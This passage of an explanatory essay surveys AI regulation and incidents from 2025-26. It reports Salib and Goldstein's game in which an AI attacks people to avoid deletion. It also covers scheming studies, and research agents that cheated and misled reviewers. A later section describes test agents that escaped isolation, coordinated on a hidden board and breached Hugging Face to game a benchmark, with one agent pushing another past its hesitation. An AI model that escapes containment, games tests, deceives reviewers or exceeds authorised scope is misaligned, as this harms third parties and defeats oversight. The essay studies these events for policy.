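Providers may not flatter users so much that users become dependent and their real relationships suffer. They also may not make replacing social contact a goal of the service. These rules go beyond Winfield's concern, because a chatbot can disclose that it is a machine and still keep someone talking all night.

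The draft expressly prohibited services that simulate an elderly user's relatives, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). The final measures dropped this prohibition. They require guidance and clear warnings for older users, and they encourage companionship services for the elderly. A widow may therefore talk to an imitation of her late husband, so in effect the regulators sided with MacDorman about older people. They were stricter than Winfield about young people, since a teenager may not have a virtual boyfriend.

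The Carnegie Endowment (2026) had asked whether the draft covered only AI companions or virtually all chatbots. The final text exempts customer service, work assistants, education and research tools unless they involve continuing emotional interaction. That still leaves a large grey area, since many people confide in the assistant they use for work.

A provider that refuses to correct a violation, or commits a serious one, can be ordered to stop the service and fined up to 100,000 yuan. The maximum fine rises to 200,000 yuan, roughly $29,000, if the violation harms someone's life or health. These fines would barely affect a large company, so the power to stop the service matters much more.

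The measures list text, images, audio and video as forms of interaction but don't mention robots' bodies. They would probably cover an android that chats with a lonely owner every evening, because it holds conversations, but they wouldn't cover a humanoid that silently stacks boxes.

### Safety standards for humanoid robots

A more ordinary danger is that a humanoid robot may fall on someone. Engineers usually make an industrial robot safe by cutting its power, which stops a fixed arm in place. But a robot balancing on two legs collapses if its motors lose power, so an emergency stop may injure someone, particularly if the robot is carrying something heavy or standing near a child.

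In 2025 the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) was developing ISO 25785-1, a standard for industrial robots that must actively keep their balance. An older standard, ISO 13482, has covered personal care robots since 2014, but it predates companies' plans to put walking humanoids in homes. Designers might have a humanoid sit down or lower itself to the floor before its power goes off. A purchaser could test this by pressing the off button many times and watching what happens, but nobody can yet test alignment that way.

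China is connecting its rules for robots to its rules for chatbots. In *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界*, 段, 王 and colleagues (2026) see the industry ministry's 2026 system of standards for humanoid robots and embodied AI as one layer of a larger framework that also covers humanlike conversation and virtual human figures. They think regulators worry that a humanlike character's influence could grow as it moves from a text window to a face and then to a body. This is plausible, though companion chatbots without bodies have already attracted devoted users.

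### Laws against AI personhood

A few governments have considered what legal status a machine should have. In October 2017 Saudi Arabia announced that it had given citizenship to Sophia, an android built by Hanson Robotics. This was mostly publicity, and Sophia was much less capable than today's chatbots. Its human face evidently helped, because it is hard to imagine a government giving citizenship to a program on a server, even a more capable one.

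Legal personhood is narrower than citizenship. A legal person can have rights and duties, such as the right to own property or the duty to answer a lawsuit. Companies have this status, although nobody thinks they have feelings. Also in 2017, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider a status of "electronic person" for the most sophisticated autonomous robots, partly to settle who pays for damage the robots cause. More than 150 experts objected in an open letter the next year, and the Commission didn't pursue the idea.

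Some American states have ruled out legal personhood for AI. Idaho did so in 2022, and North Dakota excluded AI from its legal definition of a person in 2023. Utah's law of 2024 forbids government bodies to recognise AI as a legal person, along with animals, plants, bodies of water, the weather and astronomical objects. That list suggests that legislators were at least as worried about environmental lawsuits as about robots. An Ohio bill from 2025, which concentrates on AI, would declare AI systems nonsentient and prevent them from marrying.

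These state laws keep responsibility with people, as Boden and colleagues wanted. They described a robot as a tool that is never legally responsible, and suggested registering a responsible person for each robot, as Britain does for cars. But the laws don't limit what a machine can do. An agent that cannot own a bank account may still control one through a cooperative human or a company.

### Whether to build machines that people would owe something

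Joanna Bryson, who helped write the British principles, opposes giving robots rights for a reason that doesn't depend on how intelligent they become. In *Robots should be slaves* (2010), she argues that people own robots completely and determine their goals, directly or indirectly, so treating a robot as a person misplaces responsibility that belongs to its makers and owners. She also thinks that humanising robots dehumanises people and leads to bad decisions about where to direct money and care.

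In later work, she argues that the possibility of a robot that could suffer does not refute her position, because nobody has to build one. If designers can choose whether people will owe a machine anything, they should choose a machine to which people owe nothing. For example, a household robot could keep a backup of its memory so that its owner never had to decide whether to save the robot or the cat from a fire.

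The title of her essay is unfortunate, because a slave is a person whom others wrongly treat as property, and she argues that robots should not be persons. A more serious problem is that her advice to choose not to make such robots assumes designers know what they are making. Metzinger proposes a moratorium because he worries that they may not, and if he is right, her advice is hard to follow.

Hubbard (2011), in *Do Androids Dream?*, proposes that an artefact should have a right to personhood if it can interact with its surroundings and engage in complex thought and communication, has a sense of itself and cares about its own plan for its life, and can live in a community with others based on at least mutual self-interest. It doesn't need a human shape. Today's chatbots arguably meet much of the first condition, but nobody has a reliable way to tell whether one cares about a plan for its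 life or only talks as if it did.

### A game between people and a misaligned machine

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) propose giving highly capable AI agents rights to make contracts, hold property and sue for harm, because they think this would make people safer. They avoid questions about feelings. Salib, a law professor, and Goldstein, a philosopher, consider a machine that has ended up with goals that people don't share, unlike the machine in an assistance game. They concede that forbidding such machines until alignment improves "might be wise, if feasible", but they see many political and practical barriers.

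Under present law, a company owns its AI and can delete or retrain it. If the goals of one system overlap with the company's by 40%, and those of a replacement would overlap by 80%, the company has every reason to switch. A capable AI could foresee this and try to prevent it. Salib and Goldstein model the result as a game in which each side either attacks, meaning that it tries to disempower the other permanently, or leaves the other alone:

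| | People attack | People leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, people 0 |
| AI leaves people alone | AI 0, people 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Suppose an AI and people are in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side can attack or hold back. If the AI expects people to attack, it gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by holding back. If it expects them to leave it alone, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. The AI does better to attack in either case, and so do people, so both sides end up with 1,000 when each could have had 3,000 in peace. Threatening to punish the AI doesn't help, because it already expects people to shut it down.

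A right not to be deleted could keep the peace between people and AIs, but that peace would be fragile. In Salib and Goldstein's example, the right raises the payoff of an AI that obeys its exploitative owners from 0 to 1,500 and lowers theirs from 5,000 to 3,500. The AI then prefers obeying to fighting, and people still prefer exploiting it to leaving it alone. For this to work, the right must be worth more than 1,000 to the AI and leave people with more than 3,000, which is possible only if exploiting an obedient AI was originally worth more than 4,000 to them. People would also gain by later breaking their promise not to delete the AI, and the AI would know it.

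Contracts are different because both sides gain from them. An AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time that it can use for its own goals. Without a court, each side would be tempted to take what the other supplied and give nothing back. If either can sue, both do better by keeping the bargain. In the model, each completed trade is worth 3 to each side. Courts can enforce millions of these small bargains, but a general promise not to attack would be worthless because the winner would leave no court to sue in.

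Each trade earns a side only 3, compared with 5,000 for a successful attack, but a side can attack only once and can trade repeatedly. After 1,667 trades each side has earned 5,001, more than the attack would have gained it, and there is no limit to what it can earn after that. Salib and Goldstein conclude that both sides will then prefer peace.

### Weak points in the game

The conclusion depends on patience more than they admit. They leave out discounting, which means valuing later gains less, and write that including it would generally just mean more trades. But if each trade is worth 1% less than the one before, an endless series is worth only 300, and no number of trades will reach 5,000. If both sides instead value everything 5% less for each year of delay, one trade a week is worth about 3,000 in total, which is still too little, while one trade a day is worth about 21,000. So rights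 would keep the peace only if trade were frequent or valuable enough, which is likely if AI agents make billions of contracts.

Mutual attack also remains stable in the game they solve. If people are going to attack, the AI still gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by offering to trade. Contract rights therefore turn the prisoner's dilemma into a problem of trust, much like the one facing two states that would each pause if the other did. If lasting peace is worth 6,000, a side should trade only if it thinks the other is less than 50% likely to attack at the start. If peace is worth 10,000, that threshold rises to about 83%. This is an improvement, but each side still has to believe that the other wants peace.

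Salib and Goldstein also cite evidence that trade reduces violence. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. In a randomised trial, Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. In both cases the parties were people of similar ability, and neither could copy itself or work a thousand times faster than the other.

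The game also works only if people have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein rely partly on comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything. Suppose an AI can make 100 designs or do 10 repairs in an hour, and a person can make one design or do one repair. The AI could make 10 designs in the time it takes to do one repair, so it gains by giving the person 5 designs in exchange for a repair. The person gains too, since they could have made only one design in that hour.

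Comparative advantage shows that people and an AI do better by trading than by ignoring each other, but not that the AI does better by trading than by taking the land, food and electricity people use. If the resources that support a person for an hour could run the AI for another six minutes, the AI could use them to make 10 designs itself. Trading with the person can never save it more than 9, so it would do better to take the resources, unless it would lose too much by fighting for them.

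### Whether rights could speed the loss of control

The most direct objection is that property rights would give an AI power. Salib and Goldstein describe how an AI could use contracts to obtain one unit of computing capacity and then another. It could also pay people to work for it and lobby for more rights. Salib and Goldstein's argument covers what they call moderately powerful systems, which could do great harm but would run a serious risk in an all-out conflict. However, the rights that kept such a system peaceful might also let it grow rich enough that it no longer ran that risk or needed anything from people.

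ControlAI's draft bill takes almost the opposite approach. It treats acquiring money without meaningful human direction as one of the skills that bring superintelligence closer, so a legislature could hardly adopt both proposals in full.

Salib and Goldstein answer that rights make duties possible. A court can fine an AI that owns something, and an AI that expects to gain from trade has a reason to obey the law. This works as long as the courts and police remain stronger than the AI. A legislature could try to keep them stronger by capping what an AI may own or requiring public records of its contracts. But a cap that kept the AI weak would also limit the gains from trade that give it a reason to stay peaceful.

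A company that spends billions of dollars training an AI expects to own the AI's work. If the AI had the right to sell its labour to anyone, the company might decide not to build it. Companies are therefore unlikely to lobby for such rights, but the rights could slow AI development without a ban.

### How much these rules do about a takeover

A superintelligent android might comply with every appearance, disclosure and safety rule described here while secretly copying itself to other computers. It could carry a bar code, tell everyone it is AI, remind its owner of the time every two hours and sit down safely when someone presses its emergency stop. China requires a safety assessment when a humanlike service launches and again when it reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users, but these thresholds don't measure how capable the system is.

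The Chinese regulators may once have had a wider aim. Article 3 of their December 2025 draft, which Huanqiu published, referred to preventing abuse and loss of control, but Article 3 of the final measures omits those words. In a rule about companion chatbots, "loss of control" might only have meant that the industry could become unmanageable. Fudan University's *Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy* (2026) reports that an official of the Cyberspace Administration described the final aim as the sound development and regulated use of these services.

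The rules on appearance and dependence respond to worries about deception and loneliness, and perhaps to the threat to human identity that people reported in experiments with androids. People can support all of these rules without believing in the singularity. Those who want superintelligence banned also have reason to support them, because that ban would not protect a lonely pensioner from an affectionate robot that keeps asking for paid upgrades.

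## How advanced agents and their developers have behaved

Supporters of cooperative design believe developers can make artificial agents cooperate with people. Opponents of a ban often add that the leading developers are the careful ones. Experiments and accidents in 2025 and 2026 allow a rough test of both claims.

### Training against scheming

In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, published a study of training against "scheming". A scheming model appears to do what people want while secretly pursuing something else. The researchers gave OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini written principles against deception and trained them to reason about these principles before acting. They then looked for covert actions, such as lying about finished work or failing a test on purpose, in more than 180 test environments. The rate of covert actions fell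 from 13% before the training to 0.4% afterwards for o3, and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

Some of this improvement may have come from the models recognizing the tests. After the training, their reasoning more often mentioned that they might be under evaluation, and the researchers found that this awareness made covert actions rarer. Covert actions could therefore be more common in ordinary work than in the tests.

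Even a 0.4% chance of misbehavior is a lot when many agents are working. If 1,200 agents each had that chance independently, about five would misbehave on average, and the chance that none would is below 1%. One misbehaving agent may be enough if it can send the others what it has found.

### Agents that correct other models

Some researchers hope that AI systems will do much of the alignment research themselves. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested this at Anthropic on ten kinds of bad behaviour. These included deception, agreeing with users' mistakes, power seeking and "reward hacking", in which a system gets a high score without doing what its designers wanted. For each kind, the experiment ran like this:

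1. Five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 read a survey of earlier research and propose training methods.
2. A monitor reads the code for each method and rejects it if it uses test questions or copies the behaviour of a stronger model.
3. The agent trains a small model for about half an hour on one chip.
4. A separate program tests the model and posts its score where all five agents can see it. The program disqualifies any method that clearly harms the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.
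5. The agents try again, for up to 48 hours.

The score on each test is the share of the possible improvement that a method achieves, so a method that raises a model from 60% to 80% scores 0.5 because it closes half the gap to 100%. The program combines three to five of these scores with a geometric mean, which multiplies them together and takes a root. A method that scores 0.5 on two tests and zero on a third therefore scores zero overall, which discourages agents from training for a single test.

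For all ten kinds of behaviour, the top-ranked method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers had up to eight hours each to propose a method, and the agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. But the comparison favoured the agents, because the people could not revise their ideas after seeing results and the agents' figure is the best of about 150 attempts.

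Chen and colleagues also tested whether a weaker model could improve a stronger one, which is closer to what people would need to do with superintelligence. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The trained model scored 65% on an audit of all ten behaviours, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training. This is encouraging, but the weaker model was almost as capable as the stronger one, and people had again chosen what to measure.

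The agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these, the agent reran the same model to try to get a better score by chance, but in eight it misled the reviewer about a forbidden plan. None of the methods that the study reports as successes came from cheating. Chen and colleagues warn that an agent more determined to cheat might be harder to catch, and that some failures may appear only when agents work for days at a time.

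### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several models could find and exploit weaknesses in software, with fewer safeguards than it uses in its products. OpenAI intended the agents to work separately and without internet access. Instead, they set up a shared message board, got online and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for solutions to their test (OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026)). According to Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents used the board. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that they exchanged more than 70,000 messages.

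The agents were mostly trying to cheat. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and some tasks may have had no solution. These 198 tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Most agents had already obtained the right answer by cheating, but they had read that the scorer also checked how they had found it. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check this, so the agents' continued attacks on Hugging Face could not have raised their scores.

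OpenAI also found that this kind of cheating became more common while it was training one of the models, and that the training had rewarded it. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company concluded the breach was as much a failure of alignment as of security. A stronger barrier might have contained the agents, but it would not have changed what they were trying to do.

The agents' behaviour also bears on whether they can cooperate with people. One agent recognised that nobody had asked it to interfere with a real company's systems, and it paused. Another agent then told it to go ahead and gave it a six-minute deadline. These agents cooperated well with each other, but not with the people in charge. *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior*, on LessWrong, reports that at least one agent refused to take part because it judged another agent's plan malicious, so agents in the same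 test could reach opposite conclusions about what they were allowed to do.

OpenAI had accidentally rewarded the behaviour that caused the breach and had never planned to release the main model involved, which weakens the breach as evidence against careful training. But OpenAI had published its study of training against scheming ten months earlier, so having a promising method evidently didn't ensure that all its models behaved well.

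### How OpenAI found out

The first message on the board dates from May 12. In late May, an internal team saw agents using the board and the internet. But the managers who dealt with a related outage in early July did not understand what the agents had been doing. Their repairs happened to erase the board, and OpenAI resumed testing. By July 8 the agents had built another one.

Hugging Face announced on July 16 that someone had broken into its systems. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on July 19, 68 days after the first message. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, adds that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some login credentials and found that Hugging Face had already done so.

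OpenAI then quickly disclosed its involvement, on July 21. It also published a 37-page report in August and let outside researchers examine the agents' behaviour. Companies are usually less open after a security failure. But Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company had missed or failed to act on several warnings, so more care might have prevented the breach.

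### Other agents that exceeded their instructions

In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that similar but less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic, which he runs. Anadolu Agency reported in July that Claude models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured security tests. The incidents went back to April, so at least three months passed before Anthropic disclosed the earliest.

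The Next Web reported in September that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had found related behaviour in an early version of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newest flagship. With its cyber safeguards off, the model attacked simulated targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of test runs. The older, less capable GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%.

OpenAI had another failure in September, when an internal model got around safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet. Less than a month earlier, the company had said it was responding to the Hugging Face breach with stricter isolation and monitoring. The new measures were either incomplete or not effective enough.

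### What the developers held back

OpenAI and Anthropic have since slowed some of their work, for different reasons. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) describes OpenAI's September pause and Anthropic's later delay. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra.

| Developer | Date in 2026 | What it held back | Reason |
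|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Summer | Some training of its most advanced models | The Hugging Face breach |
| OpenAI | September | Training of its most powerful models | Unauthorised internet access by an internal model |
| OpenAI | October | Planned public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests |
| Anthropic | From November, until at least January 2027 | Pretraining of its next model | Higher standards of security and alignment |

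Pretraining is the long, expensive first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities. Anthropic says no incident prompted its delay, whereas OpenAI acted after something had gone wrong. On this evidence Anthropic looks somewhat more careful, though the comparison relies on each company's account of its own motives.

UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) gives reasons for caution about the delay. Anthropic is continuing smaller research projects, which will make up some of the lost time. The announcement also came eleven days after the company's shares began trading, following a sale that raised $81.3 billion, so it had an obvious interest in seeming responsible. But Anthropic has also moved dozens of technical staff from improving models' capabilities to alignment and security, and is moving more than 100 others, which is a greater commitment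 than publishing an essay.

In *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, the LessWrong user StanislavKrym (2026) quotes Amodei's estimate that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If Amodei is right, a six-week delay would use up between an eighth and a quarter of that lead. A company would still be ahead after one such delay, but a few more would eliminate most of its lead.

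Anthropic is also introducing a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to help improve later ones. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Amodei wants the law to require an initial wait of 60 to 90 days, and that he describes Anthropic's own steps as experiments, not permanent commitments. If a developer finished a new frontier model every six months, 14 days would be about 8% of the cycle, while 60 to 90 days would be a third to a half.

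Amodei's caution about permanent commitments follows a change in Anthropic's own policy. Semafor reported in February 2026 that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. This promise is weaker than the old one, because a company may believe that safe AI is possible and still lack the safeguards for its next model.

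The November delay went beyond what the weakened pledge required, so Anthropic's recent conduct has been better than its written commitments. But rivals and governments cannot rely on that conduct, because the company may end it whenever it likes.

### Asking everyone to slow down

Many people who build these systems want development to slow down. By July 28, a week after OpenAI admitted its role in the breach, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies had signed a public statement called "Pacing the Frontier". akrolsmir (2026) saved a copy of the list, *Pacing the Frontier*, in which 267 of the signatories are anonymous. The signatures are good evidence that people inside the companies are worried, but few employees can delay a training run.

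Amodei took up the phrase in September and proposed slowing down in three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. Second, democratic countries and their companies would agree on safety standards and limits on speed. Third, the governments of those countries would seek an arrangement with authoritarian ones. He argued that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger if researchers spent it on alignment. He had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much about the risks from them.

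Amodei doesn't support a ban. In his November essay, he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He also argued that the size of the risk depends on developers' choices, which is the main assumption behind cooperative design.

In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic is racing towards superintelligence and so encouraging others to do the same, and that even Anthropic's safety standards are far too low. Amodei thinks a leading company has more influence on its rivals' safety practices, but admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

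OpenAI published a proposal on the same day as Amodei's second essay. It wants limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence, with new safeguards before developers cross each limit. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that OpenAI also wants common standards, so that companies that take longer over safety do not lose out to faster ones. OpenAI is using the argument about less careful developers to support regulation. OpenAI and Anthropic now both say that competition puts companies that show restraint at a disadvantage, and conclude that the rules should apply to their rivals too.

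The Trump administration prefers voluntary promises. On September 29, six companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) describes its four layers of control:

- monitoring of models during training and use, partly to ensure that they do not break into other systems
- an internal team to check that the monitoring works
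- an outside auditor
- an independent committee of the company's board to review the audits and make sure that the company fixes any problems

The accord has no formal means of enforcement, and Trump has called it "morally binding". If an auditor finds a serious problem, only a committee of the company's own board has a duty to act.

On December 3, US officials met the signatories of the accord: SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire auditors by December 31. They also committed to minimum internal standards by January 31, 2027, and aim to have their board committees meet by the same date. Outsiders can check whether a company has hired an auditor, but they will learn much less about its safety unless it publishes the auditor's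 findings.

### Why nobody can rank developers by their incidents

It is tempting to count each company's incidents and call the one with the fewest the most careful. But the number that the public hears about depends on four things:

reported incidents = runs × rate of incidents × share detected × share disclosed

Suppose one company runs its agents a million times and reports five incidents, while another runs its own 10,000 times and reports one. The first company reports five times as many incidents, but its rate is one-twentieth of the second's. Now suppose two companies have the same number of runs and the same true incident rate, but the first detects and discloses 80% of its incidents and the second 10%. The first will look eight times as dangerous.

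Developers seldom publish these quantities. The controlled studies are more useful because they give the number of attempts, such as the 1,601 in Anthropic's experiment. For the Hugging Face breach, the public knows roughly how many agents used the message board, but not how often agents in OpenAI's other tests and training runs had behaved similarly.

The outside investigators, two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, could not supply that figure. They spent six days at OpenAI. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at the events of July 7 to 13. That period excludes the May warnings and the weeks of training that had rewarded cheating, the most relevant evidence of whether OpenAI had been careful.

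METR has since asked for much wider access after serious incidents. It wants investigators to be able to run the models themselves, interview staff and search training records to find out how often similar things have happened, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. With such access to several companies, investigators could begin to compare how often these incidents happen at each one. The US Federal Trade Commission may get some of the evidence sooner, since Baker Botts expects the agency's investigation of several AI companies to compel executives to testify and companies to release documents.

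Comparing American and Chinese developers is harder still. All six signatories of the accord are American, and the outside investigation of the breach covered only OpenAI. If a Chinese laboratory reports no incidents, it may have had none, failed to notice them or kept them secret.

The argument that a ban would leave the field to less careful developers depends on how careful American and Chinese developers are. The leading American developers have sometimes been careless or slow to notice trouble, and have sometimes been willing to give up some of their lead for safety. Their record gives no reason to assume that Chinese developers are worse or better. An incident hotline that the United States has set up with China could eventually help with the comparison, if both governments report embarrassing incidents as well as harmless ones.
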